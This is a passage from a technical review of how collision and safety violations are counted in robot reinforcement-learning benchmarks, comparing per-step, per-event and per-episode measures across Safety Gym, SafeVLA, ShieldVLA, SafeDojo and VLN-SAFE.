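A slow computer can raise the step count even if the policy's actions stay the same. In the simplest arrangement that Wen and colleagues test, the robot stops after each chunk and holds its position until the next one arrives. A delay of 200 ms adds four waiting steps to every five executed actions, so a press against an object that spans 20 actions lasts 36 control steps. Running the model while the robot moves removes these pauses.

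### Longer episodes contain more violations

A longer episode gives a robot more time to hit something. Suppose contacts begin independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per second, where λ now stands for an event rate rather than the Lagrange multiplier, and the episode lasts T seconds. Divide the episode into n short intervals. The chance that a contact begins in any one of them is about λT/n, so the chance that none begins in the whole episode is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches exp(−λT), which gives

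P(any violation) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Even if the robot's behavior stays the same, the share of episodes that contain a violation rises with episode length. With λ = 0.01, or one contact per 100 seconds on average, it is 9.5% for 10-second episodes, 45% for 60-second episodes and 95% for five-minute episodes.

The formula also works in reverse. If a fraction p of episodes contain a violation, the rate is λ = −ln(1 − p)/T. Suppose violations occur in 20% of one benchmark's 15-second episodes and 35% of another's 40-second episodes. The rates are about 0.015 and 0.011 contacts per second, so the robot with violations in a larger share of its episodes starts contacts less often.

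This conversion fails when contacts cluster. A robot that knocks a cup while trying to grasp it may knock it again on the next two attempts. If contacts come in groups of three and the overall rate is still 0.01 per second, groups begin at a third of that rate. About 18% of 60-second episodes contain a violation, rather than the 45% that the formula predicts.

Differences between scenes have a similar effect. If half of the scenes have a rate of 0.02 and the rest have no obstacles within reach, the average rate is again 0.01. The violation rate is 9.1% for 10-second episodes, close to the formula's 9.5%, but 35% for 60-second episodes, and it cannot exceed 50% at any episode length. Tests with short episodes would therefore do little to reveal that the formula fails for long ones.

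The risk can also vary within an episode. If a robot hits things only during the two seconds when it reaches into a shelf, extending the episode after that point adds no violations.

Readers can check the formula against studies that report both the average event count and the violation rate. The violation rate should be 1 − exp(−E[N]), so an average of 0.6 events should go with a rate of 45%. A much lower rate means that contacts cluster in some episodes, while a higher one means that they are spread more evenly than chance would produce, as when a robot bumps the same table exactly once in every run.

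### What ends an episode

Most robot episodes end at success or at a time limit, so policies with different speeds have different amounts of time in which to cause contacts. If two policies both start contacts at a rate of 0.01 per second, but one finishes in 10 s and the other in 60 s, their episode violation rates are 9.5% and 45%. The slower policy is worse for someone who needs the task done, because it causes more contacts per completed task.

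A cost rate can favor a slower policy. If the robot in the three-contact episode took 40 s instead of 20 s but made the same contacts for just as long, its cost rate would halve from 12.75% to about 6.4%. Waiting motionless at the end of the episode would also lower the rate. A budget on total cost per episode does not have this problem, because steps without contact add nothing to the total.

Episode lengths can differ enough between policies to change the cost rate noticeably. On the longest tasks in its main simulated test, *SafeDojo* reports an average of 461 steps per episode for a policy trained on reward alone and 525 for one trained with SafeVLA. The two policies succeeded without a collision almost equally often, in 31.5% and 31.0% of episodes. If both spent the same number of steps in contact per episode, SafeVLA's cost rate would be 12% lower only because its episodes were longer.

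Time limits can change with the hardware too. Wen and colleagues allow 600 executed actions per episode and extend the deadline to make up for pauses. A full episode lasts 30 s at 20 Hz with no delay, and 54 s with a 200 ms delay and a robot that stops to wait. A stationary robot starts few new contacts in a static scene, so most of the extra time would lower any rate per step or per second.

Ending the episode at the first violation prevents any later contact. The three-contact episode would stop at step 60 with a step count of 1, before the brush and press. This suits a task in which one collision ends the attempt anyway. But the count doesn't distinguish a robot that would have pulled back from one that would have kept pushing, and a policy trained this way gets no practice at pulling back after contact.

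An evaluator can still recover the event rate from such episodes by dividing the number of violations by the time the episodes lasted. With λ = 0.01 per second and a 60-second limit, 45% of episodes end early and the average length is 45.1 s. Dividing the average of 0.451 violations per episode by 45.1 s gives the correct rate of 0.01 per second, while dividing by the nominal 60 s gives 0.0075, a quarter too low.

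### Learning with small time steps

A higher control frequency detects more short contacts but makes some policies harder to train. Many algorithms use a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Choosing a different action for only a few milliseconds hardly affects that total. Tallec and colleagues prove that the differences between actions shrink in proportion to the time step and vanish in continuous time, so Q-learning cannot rank actions there. With a small but nonzero step, the differences still exist, but errors in the estimates can easily be larger.

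They tested this on five simulated control tasks, with several time steps and five training runs for each setting. As the time step shrank, DDPG, a standard method, did worse on two walking tasks and became more erratic on a pendulum. Their method learns the value of each state separately from the advantage of each action, and divides the advantage by the time step so that it doesn't vanish as the step shrinks. This method worked well across time steps on three of the tasks, but not clearly on Half-Cheetah, a running task. The results on the fifth task were too noisy to interpret.

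Constrained training often uses a second estimate of this kind for future cost, and the same argument applies to it. If the cost is contact time, staying in contact for one more step adds only that step's duration, which is tiny at a high frequency. But with an event cost, an action that starts a contact at the edge of an obstacle adds 1, however short the step is. The proofs assume that values change smoothly from state to state, and Tallec and colleagues note that some actions keep a large effect where values jump.

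The time step also affects how a robot explores. Tallec and colleagues prove that if a robot picks a random action with a fixed probability at every step, the randomness averages out as the steps get shorter. A robot trained at 100 Hz may therefore try less varied movements than one trained at 10 Hz with the same exploration setting, and so find fewer of the things it could hit.

*Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition* later showed that policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, also fail at very small steps, as Q-learning does, partly because their estimates become extremely noisy. It proposes repeating an action only while the robot stays within a region that the policy chooses along with the action, so the robot can still react when the situation changes. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) notes that a policy can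 miss important changes between decisions when steps are large, and that very small steps weaken the learning signal.

The difficulty seems to be mainly in training. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), policies trained with continuous-time methods performed about equally well when tested at different time steps.

### Adding up collision probabilities along a path

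Motion planning has a closely related problem. A planner that is unsure of the robot's future position often estimates the probability of collision at each of a series of waypoints and adds up the probabilities. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, showed that this sum can grow without limit as the planner adds waypoints, even though the path and its true risk stay the same.

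The planner models the robot's position with a normal distribution, which never reaches zero, so the collision probability at every point of a given path is at least some small positive number ε. With k waypoints, these probabilities sum to at least kε, which grows without limit as k increases. Other planners treat the waypoints as independent and multiply the probabilities of avoiding collision at each one, so the estimated risk approaches 100% as k increases. With enough waypoints, a planner using either method would reject every path.

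In one of the two-dimensional tests, the true collision probability was about 1%, but summing the waypoint probabilities gave 22.7% and treating the waypoints as independent gave 20.4%. The sum is the expected step count, E[S], with waypoints in place of control steps. If the individual waypoint estimates were accurate, a path with any collision would be in collision at about 22 waypoints on average. Doubling the number of waypoints would roughly double that figure, just as doubling the control frequency doubles the steps in a contact.

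Using fewer waypoints can miss collisions, because the robot can cut a corner between two of them. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, therefore add up the probability that the robot enters a collision during each interval. A robot can enter a collision for the first time in only one interval, so the exact first-entry probabilities add up to the true risk. Their approximation gets closer to that risk as the intervals shrink. This replaces the per-step count with the per-episode count, which records only whether a run had any collision. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) keeps the waypoints but uses the mathematics of random motion to bound the risk between them, which gives tighter bounds than the usual sum.

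*Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (Mazouz, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares planners that check risk only when a new sensor reading is due with planners that also check between readings. The combined risk of hitting an obstacle or exceeding the control limits had to stay below 10% at every moment. In the hardest of four environments, which had a narrow passage, none of the plans from one widely used planner met this requirement when it checked only at the readings, but 91% did when it also checked in between. In the easiest environment, the figures were 61% and 100%. The planner with the extra checks still checks only a finite set of moments, but they are much closer together than the sensor readings.

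## Training experiments with summed costs and whole-episode limits

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2019, did much to spread the convention of summing a 0-or-1 cost over the steps of an episode. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Later experiments with VLAs kept the sum but changed what goes into it, and some researchers have tried to limit violations per episode instead.

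### Safety Gym and the cost rate

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and drives on a flat plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. Each robot has three tasks, and each task has two densities of unsafe elements, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a policy can't memorize a safe route.

Among the unsafe elements, a step count suits hazards better than vases. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, and the cost measures how long it stays inside. A real vase breaks at the first hard knock, but a robot that nudges one for 30 steps incurs 30 times the cost of a robot that touches it for one step.

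In the experiments, the limit was an undiscounted total cost of 25 per episode. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the robot could spend 2.5% of its steps in violation. The paper doesn't give the simulated length of a step, but if it were 0.02 s, the limit would allow half a second of violation in a 20-second episode.

Ray and colleagues mention other possible limits, including one on the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some value C. With C = 1, that is a limit on the episode violation rate. They chose the plain sum for their experiments.

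To judge a whole training run, they use the cost rate ρ, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. If the average episode lasts T steps, the average training episode is within the budget d when

ρ × T ≤ d

With a budget of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, ρ can be at most 0.025. The two simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so a run at this rate would contain 250,000 violating steps.

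Ray and colleagues call this choice of measure "potentially controversial" and defend it mainly by arguing that a lower rate means "fewer unsafe things happened". A rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, which a total does not. The rate includes all the harm done in training, rather than only the excess over the budget, because equal costs typically mean equal risk.

That argument holds only if each unit of cost is one unsafe event, but here it is one unsafe step. The rate also falls when the same violations end sooner. If a robot enters five hazard zones per episode and crosses each in 5 steps instead of 10, its cost falls from 50 to 25, which is within the budget, although it still enters five zones.

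Ray and colleagues do acknowledge that the cost rate doesn't reflect how stable a run is. If half of the training episodes have a cost of 50 and the rest have none, the cost rate is 0.025, the same as if every episode had a cost of 25. They consider the unstable run clearly worse. A much longer run can also dilute harm from early in training.

Keeping to the limit reduced the reward. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method that restricts how far each update can change the policy. Averaged over the 18 environments, adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO cut both the cost rate and the reward to about a quarter of their unconstrained values. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update, kept 78% of the reward and 65% of the cost rate, but in almost every environment it did not fully meet the limit.

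*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a newer benchmark library. *SafeDreamer* (2023) trains policies with a learned model of the environment and tests this method on five of the library's environments, whose names combine the same robots, tasks and levels as Safety Gym's. Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang and Yaodong Yang, who co-wrote *Safety-Gymnasium*, later worked on SafeVLA, which applies a summed cost to household robots.

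### Two units in SafeVLA's cost

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety-CHORES for SafeVLA. A simulated robot does three kinds of task in computer-generated houses. It finds an object in Safety-ObjNav, picks up an object in front of it in Safety-PickUp, and does both in Safety-Fetch. At each step the policy picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning 30° or moving the arm 2 cm. An episode has at most 600 steps. The actions have no stated duration, so steps can't be converted into seconds.

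Five rules define what is unsafe. Two depend only on the current state and action, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which it breaks them. The other three depend on a sequence of events, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 only at the last step of the violating sequence. A policy that pushes against a wall in a tight corner for 30 steps can therefore incur a total cost of 30, while one that takes 30 steps to knock over a group of fragile objects can incur a cost of 1.

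Zhang and colleagues report the average cost for each rule, so readers can separate the two units. They compare their results with those of FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting model for task success alone.

| Rule | What breaks it | When the robot pays 1 | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Collisions in a confined space | Every violating step | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Dangerous equipment | Contact with a hazard such as a lit stove | Every violating step | 0.020 | 0.065 |
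| Blind spots | Hitting something seen earlier but now out of view | Once per violating stretch | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collections | Disturbing fragile objects that stand close together | Once per violating stretch | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical points | Dislodging an object in an unstable position | Once per violating stretch | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Total | | | 12.010 | 1.770 |

The combined cost from the two rules that count every step fell from 7.81 to 0.60, or by 92%. The combined cost from the three rules that count each stretch once fell from 4.20 to 1.17, or by 72%. A robot can reduce the per-step costs by having fewer violations or by ending them sooner, but ending a violation sooner doesn't reduce a cost that is counted once. The 72% is therefore the better guide to how many violations SafeVLA prevented, although it covers only three of the rules.

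The makeup of the total cost also changed. Before safety training (FLaRe), 65% of it came from the per-step rules, so a unit of cost usually represented one step in violation. After safety training (SafeVLA), 66% came from the rules that count each violation once, so a unit usually represented an entire violation.

The total also counts overlapping violations separately. If the robot hits a stove in a tight corner, that step can add 2 to the total, whereas the Safety Gym experiments would have counted 1. The only increase in the table is for dangerous equipment, from 0.020 with FLaRe to 0.065. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five rules, which is true relative to the starting model (0.218 for this rule) but not relative to FLaRe.

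They acknowledge that applying a penalty only at the end of a stretch is a first attempt. It gives the learning algorithm little help in finding which earlier action caused the problem. They also apply the same penalty to every violation, because severity depends on context. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory matters more than dropping a cup at home.

### SafeVLA's budget and its 83.58% reduction

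SafeVLA discounts its training constraint with γ = 0.99, so late violations hardly count toward it, but reports the cost in its results as an undiscounted sum.

The budget is 20% of the cost at which FLaRe's training settles. For Safety-ObjNav, that cost was 11.5982, which gives a budget of about 2.32. SafeVLA's cost in testing was 1.854. A discounted total can't exceed an undiscounted one, so on this task the policy was within the budget by either measure.

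Zhang and colleagues set the budget as a percentage of the baseline's cost to avoid an arbitrary absolute number. The drawback is that a worse baseline produces a larger budget. If FLaRe had pressed against walls for twice as long, the per-step part of its cost would have doubled, and SafeVLA's budget would have been larger for the same houses and tasks.

The results for the three tasks are:

| Task | FLaRe's cost | SafeVLA's cost | Reduction | FLaRe's success rate | SafeVLA's success rate |
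|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 12.356 | 1.854 | 85.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Safety-PickUp | 7.076 | 0.372 | 94.7% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Safety-Fetch | 43.364 | 8.084 | 81.4% | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Sum of the costs | 62.796 | 10.310 | 83.58% | | |

The paper reports an "average" cost reduction of 83.58%, which matches the fall in the sum of the three costs, from 62.796 for FLaRe to 10.310 for SafeVLA. Safety-Fetch makes up 69% of FLaRe's sum, so it dominates the result. Averaging the three percentage reductions instead gives 87.0%. Another table in the paper lists SafeVLA's Safety-Fetch cost under the same normal conditions as 8.984, which would lower the reduction in the sum to 82.1%. The cost fell a great deal by all three calculations.

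A fixed penalty worked less well. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the cost directly from FLaRe's reward, the cost fell to 4.755 on Safety-ObjNav and 18.19 on Safety-Fetch, but the success rate on Safety-Fetch also fell, from 60.5% to 45%. On Safety-PickUp the cost rose slightly, from 7.076 to 7.496.

The training scenes also mattered. With the same training method and constraint, SafeVLA's cost on Safety-ObjNav rose from 1.854 to 5.01 when the robot had trained in simple one-room scenes without the risky arrangements. Under a budget, a robot can only learn to avoid violations that it has a chance to commit during training.

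### Costs when the robot cannot succeed

Zhang and colleagues also tested the policies with unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. FLaRe's average cost was 71.68 per episode, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA and 14.63 for the imitation-trained model that both started from. The researchers attribute the high costs to risky behavior such as repeated collisions.

The results don't include the number or length of the collisions, so a sum of 71.68 could come from dozens of separate bumps or from a few long pushes against the same door. The robot would need better obstacle avoidance to reduce the bumps, and a way to detect when it is stuck to reduce the long pushes.

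Some of SafeVLA's low cost comes from moving less. When the robot found no way to carry out the instruction, it often explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped. This is sensible when a task is impossible, but it gave SafeVLA fewer chances to hit something than the policy it was compared with.

Episode length may also affect the results of the ordinary tests. FLaRe's cost and success were negatively correlated (−0.39), and Zhang and colleagues suggest that unsafe behavior contributes to failure or accompanies it. But an episode that times out has all 600 steps in which to accumulate cost, far more than a quick success. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if the robot's average cost per step were the same in both.

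### Whole-episode limits on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues developed a training method that can, in principle, limit the episode violation rate directly. It starts with an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if the estimated effect on safety is acceptable. Otherwise, it uses the closest update that meets a safety condition. The theory covers any quantity that depends on a whole episode, including the episode flag.

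In practice, the flag "tends to stall learning", which they say may be because it is sparse. They don't report a separate experiment on this, so the size of the effect is unknown. Learning could stall because the flag gives each episode a single number, which the basic calculation attributes equally to every action. If a humanoid loses its balance at step 480 of 500, the calculation gives each of the 479 earlier steps as much weight as the mistake itself. A summed cost allows the algorithm to attribute to each action only the violations that come after it.

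They therefore trained on a cost for each step. An unsafe step adds 1 − δ/T to the total cost, where δ is the acceptable episode violation rate and T is the number of steps in the episode. A safe step subtracts up to δ/T, and less near the edge of the safe region. The average total must be zero or less, so the safe steps have to offset the unsafe ones.

This limit on unsafe steps is very strict. The humanoid had 500-step episodes and a δ of 0.1, so even with full credit for every safe step, it was allowed only one unsafe step in 5,000. The drone had 1,000-step episodes and a δ of 0.05, so it was allowed only one in 20,000. By comparison, Safety Gym's limit allowed one in 40.

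The implementation differs from the theory in a way that probably helps. Mestres and colleagues estimated the cost from segments of 24 or 32 steps, which can begin anywhere in an episode. A violation at step 480 therefore has much more weight than it would in a discounted sum that starts at step 1, the case Proposition 4 covers.

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in 10 s episodes at 50 Hz. Its violations were mostly bad postures rather than contacts. While walking, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, limit its lean and keep its center of pressure between its feet. The drone, a small Crazyflie, flew among fixed and moving obstacles at 100 Hz, also for 10 s. Coming within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the edge of the arena counted as a violation, but only contact ended the episode.

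Mestres and colleagues measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and averaged the learning curves over five training runs. On the humanoid tasks, the new method had far fewer violating episodes than plain PPO, with similar rewards. On the drone, it kept the share low throughout training. They then ran the policies on real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

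The comparison with other constrained methods covered only the squatting task. The new method was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned a similar reward, and it was safer than CPO and earned a higher reward. However, the PPO-Lagrangian baseline limited the average cost per step, so the methods differed in their constraints as well as their algorithms. Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well as the new method when the penalty had the right weight, but the new method needed no search for that weight.

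These experiments show that a policy trained on a per-step cost can still have a low episode violation rate if the step budget is strict enough, but they don't show that training on the flag itself works.

### ShieldVLA's worst future moment

Tayal and Nambi replace the sum with reachability, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which a robot can still avoid every violation. Each observation o has a safety margin ℓ(o), which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. A learned function Q, called a critic, estimates the lowest margin that lies ahead if the robot takes action a and then acts as safely as possible:

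Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(o) + γ min{ℓ(o), E[max Q(o′, a′)]}

Here o′ and a′ are the next observation and action. This critic takes the smaller of the current and future margins, whereas an ordinary cost critic adds the current cost to the expected future cost. A second violation therefore changes the estimate only if it is worse than the first. In this respect the critic resembles the episode flag. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid a violation.

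The policy learns only to increase the reward where the critic estimates that the robot is safe, and only to increase the safety estimate where the critic estimates danger. With a Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, the penalty affects learning everywhere. The method still uses a summed cost, because the safety updates become stronger when the mean cost per episode exceeds a budget and weaker when it doesn't.

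Tayal and Nambi tested this part of the design on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, by keeping the same critic but using its estimates as a Lagrangian penalty. The success rate fell from 54% to 33%, and the mean cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

They compared the full method with SafeVLA in five environments, with 200 test episodes in each:

| Environment | SafeVLA's cost | ShieldVLA's cost | Reduction | SafeVLA's success rate | ShieldVLA's success rate |
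|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% | 22% | 32% |
| TurtleBot | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% | 59% | 68% |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% | 34% | 49% |
| Franka robot arm | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% | 34% | 45% |

The reported average reduction of 57% doesn't match these figures. The five reductions average 47%, and the summed costs fall by 55%. Adding the costs makes little sense anyway, because a step means something different in each environment. On the TurtleBot, a unit of cost is a 0.1 s step inside the obstacle's radius, so the mean time there fell from 1.46 s to 0.69 s per episode. The Franka arm's steps last 0.02 s (50 Hz) and its episodes end on contact with the obstacle, so its mean cost of 3.50 must include something besides contact, such as coming too close.

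In the main results, an episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation. This may explain why SafeVLA's navigation success rate is 59% here but 86.5% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, although its mean cost is nearly the same (1.82 and 1.854). If the policies behaved alike in both sets of tests, about a third of the episodes in which SafeVLA reached the goal contained a violation.

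There are reasons to doubt that estimate. The unconstrained model in Tayal and Nambi's navigation tests has a 45% success rate and a cost of 13.2, close to the 43% and 13.5 that Zhang and colleagues report for their starting model, which they scored without requiring safety. An appendix to the ShieldVLA paper also defines success in the car environment as simply reaching the goal. The stricter definition may not apply everywhere, and some of the gap for SafeVLA may come from retraining it.

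A policy can also get a low cost by doing little. In the navigation tests, another safety method, VisionCBF, had the lowest cost, 1.22, but succeeded in only 24% of episodes. Requiring both success and safety in the same episode prevents a robot from scoring well by standing still.

### Graded and yes-or-no danger signals

ShieldVLA normally learns from a graded margin, which becomes smaller as the robot gets closer to danger. Tayal and Nambi also trained it with a fixed margin of +1 for every safe step and −5 for every collision step:

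| Environment | Success rate, yes-or-no signal | Success rate, graded signal | Cost, yes-or-no signal | Cost, graded signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka robot arm | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

They conclude that the yes-or-no signal makes performance collapse in three of the four environments. The table supports this for the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, but the difference in navigation is only three percentage points. In fetching, the yes-or-no signal led to more successes and a higher cost.

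Their explanation is that the signal contains no information about danger until the robot collides. The critic then marks too much of the space as unsafe, and the policy avoids obstacles instead of reaching the goal. This fits the results for the TurtleBot and the arm, where the yes-or-no signal lowered both the cost and the success rate.

The sparsity of an episode flag differs from the sparsity that Mestres and colleagues encountered with a yes-or-no margin. The margin gives the critic a label at every step, so the critic can learn when a collision happened, but an episode flag doesn't include the timing. Poor results with a yes-or-no margin therefore don't establish how much worse an episode flag would be.

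### SafeDojo's predicted contacts

*SafeDojo* reduces the need for real collisions in training by predicting them. Its safety model makes predictions from an internal summary of the current video frames and the next eight planned actions. The model was trained on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. On imagined runs held out from training, it scored 91% to 97% at distinguishing contact from no contact, where guessing would score 50%.

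If the predictions were always exactly 0 or 1, the constrained quantity, the average of the 16 highest probabilities in a run, would be the number of contact steps, capped at 16, divided by 16. A run with one contact step would score 1/16, or 0.0625, and a run with 16 or more would score 1. The budget of 0.2 would allow an average of 3.2 counted contact steps per run. After 16 contact steps, further contact would not raise a run's score, much as further violations have no effect on an episode flag after the first.

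The ceiling matters if contacts are long. In the test task where 28% of episodes had collisions and episodes averaged 8.72 contact steps overall, the episodes with collisions averaged about 31. At least some of them went well past the point at which a perfect version of this measure would stop counting.

Training compares 16 candidate runs from the same starting point and favors those with more predicted success and less predicted contact. The weight on contact is a Lagrange multiplier. Training used only 20 to 100 updates, and the result depended heavily on the hand-chosen starting weight. Success without a collision was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. A constraint is supposed to remove the need to choose a penalty weight by hand.

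The main tests used a simulated robot arm with an obstacle near the target object. *SafeDojo* reports both ordinary success and safe success, which is the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Successes that included a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.12% | 39.00% | 25% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 17% |
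| *SafeDojo* | 64.50% | 53.25% | 17% |

SafeDojo's safe success rate is 8.25 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's because it completes more tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the same for both, so collisions occurred in the same share of completed tasks. When obstacles were farther from the target but still in the arm's path, the safe success rates were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

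The safety model appears to contribute, since removing it in a test on one task lowered safe success from 48% to 38%. Keeping the multiplier fixed raised ordinary success from 60% to 68% and lowered safe success from 48% to 46%, but the drop in safe success is too small to mean much on a single task.

### Comparing counts under the same algorithm

None of these experiments trains the same algorithm under different counts. SafeVLA and FLaRe differ in whether they have a safety constraint. The humanoid comparison changes both the algorithm and the form of the limit. ShieldVLA's yes-or-no test changes how severe each step appears, while its penalty test changes how the policy uses the critic. SafeDojo's tests remove parts of the method or change the weight on safety, but keep the same 16-step measure.

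A direct test would use one robot, one set of tasks and one algorithm, and would change only whether the cost counts steps, events or violating episodes. The budgets would need to be set carefully, since a limit of 2 steps and a limit of 2 events are not equally strict. One option is to tune each budget until the policies have the same success rate, then compare the remaining harm. Every final policy would need to be scored on all three counts and on contact time, whichever cost it was trained on.

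If policies learn to respond to the incentives of each cost, a step cost should produce the shortest contacts, an event cost should produce the fewest contacts, and a flag cost should produce the most episodes without contact. But the algorithm could reduce these differences. For example, a robot that learns to stay far from every obstacle would score well on every count, whichever one it trained on.

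## The same robot runs scored by steps, events and episodes

An evaluator can apply several counting methods to the same recorded runs. The robot's movements are identical, so any difference in the results comes from the counting method. Pham and colleagues did this with VLN-SAFE, their indoor navigation benchmark.

### How VLN-SAFE records contact

The benchmark tests six published agents without retraining them. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020, StreamVLN and OmniNav are VLAs, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan routes over a graph of waypoints. Each agent attempted 1,839 episodes from R2R-CE, a standard set of directions for indoor routes. An episode ends when the agent issues a stop command or has taken 500 actions. The episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, measured along a walkable path.

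The simulator, Habitat, confines the agent to a map of walkable floor. If a forward step would take the agent off that floor, the simulator shortens the step, and the benchmark records a collision. Turning on the spot never counts as a collision, even next to a wall, so a turn ends a collision event.

A setting determines whether the agent moves along the edge of an obstacle after contact (sliding) or stays roughly where it was (blocking). Pham and colleagues ran the same episodes in the same order under both settings. Sliding is the usual choice in published work, but only three of the papers they surveyed state their setting.

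The collision flag doesn't measure force, speed or damage. The agents also have no objects to pick up or move. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so its mix of short and long contacts could be quite different.

### Rankings by steps and by events

Five of the agents have both counts under blocking, which also gives their mean event length.

| Agent | Collision steps per episode | Events per episode | Mean event length in steps |
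|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 299.8 | 3.63 | 82.6 |
| StreamVLN | 201.5 | 46.78 | 4.3 |
| ETPNav | 21.1 | 2.15 | 9.8 |
| OmniNav | 18.7 | 3.36 | 5.6 |
| ETP-R1 | 18.1 | 2.60 | 7.0 |

CMA is the worst agent by collision steps, but StreamVLN has almost 13 times as many collision events. ETPNav is third worst by steps and best by events. With a limit of 5 events per episode, CMA would pass and StreamVLN would fail. With a limit of 250 collision steps per episode, StreamVLN would pass and CMA would fail, because it collides on about 300.

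Most of StreamVLN's events seem to be repeats. Pham and colleagues found that 98.6% of StreamVLN's collision steps and 99.3% of CMA's started from a position and heading where an earlier forward step had failed. Applying the remaining shares to the step counts leaves about 2.8 collision steps per episode from new combinations of position and heading for StreamVLN and 2.1 for CMA, so the two agents have new collisions at similar rates. After a collision, CMA keeps pushing forward, while StreamVLN probably turns away and back again, starting a new event each time.

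By this estimate of new positions, OmniNav is the worst of the five, at 3.3 per episode, and ETPNav is the best, at 1.9.

### A reversal between collisions and episodes

*HA-VLN 2.0* (2025), a navigation benchmark with moving people, shows a similar reversal. It reports the average number of collisions per instruction and the share of instructions with at least one collision, adjusting both for encounters the agent can't avoid. An earlier version, *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024), introduced the two measures because they capture different aspects of collision avoidance.

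In the test buildings, a reduced version of the benchmark's CMA agent averaged 28.33 collisions and collided on 69% of instructions. The full version averaged 9.23 collisions but collided on 72% of instructions. Among agents trained without the moving people, ETPNav averaged 5.64 collisions and the reduced CMA agent averaged 36.53. Both collided on 73% of instructions, so they would appear equally safe under an episode flag.

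These "collisions" behave more like steps than events. When *HA-VLN 2.0* lengthened the steps of BEVBert, another navigation agent, from 10 cm to 25 cm, the agent's average number of collisions in unfamiliar buildings fell from 12.60 to 4.71. The share of instructions with a collision hardly changed, at 54% and 55%. Making the steps 2.5 times as long cut the average by a factor of 2.7, which is about the drop expected if every step in contact counts as a collision. A count of unbroken contacts should change much less.

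With 1 m steps, the average fell to 0.63 and the share to 26%. This is partly because the benchmark checks for a collision only at the end of each step, so an agent can jump past a person. Checking every 25 cm along the way cut BEVBert's success rate almost to zero.

Papers also use the term "collision rate" for different measures. In *VLNVerse* (2025), it is the frequency of collision events in an episode. In *TANGO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk through cluttered rooms, it is the share of episodes with any collision. For trials on a real robot, *TANGO* reports the mean number of collisions instead. *AdaVLN* (2024) measures the share of navigation time that the agent spends in contact.

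### A guard that cuts steps but not always events

Pham and colleagues also built a collision guard, a program that checks each forward step before the agent takes it. It vetoes a step if an earlier step from the same position and heading failed, or if the depth cameras show that the step would end within 5 cm of an obstacle. After a veto, it turns the agent toward a clear direction, usually moves it one step forward, and returns control to the policy.

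| Agent, under blocking | Steps without guard | Steps with guard | Events without guard | Events with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 299.8 | 6.3 | 3.63 | 5.78 |
| StreamVLN | 201.5 | 6.8 | 46.78 | 6.29 |
| ETPNav | 21.1 | 3.0 | 2.15 | 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 18.7 | 7.1 | 3.36 | 6.27 |
| ETP-R1 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 2.60 | 2.65 |

The guard reduces harm by 62% to 98% for every agent when harm is counted in steps. When it is counted in events, only StreamVLN improves. ETP-R1's event count stays about the same, while the count rises by 17% for ETPNav, 59% for CMA and 87% for OmniNav.

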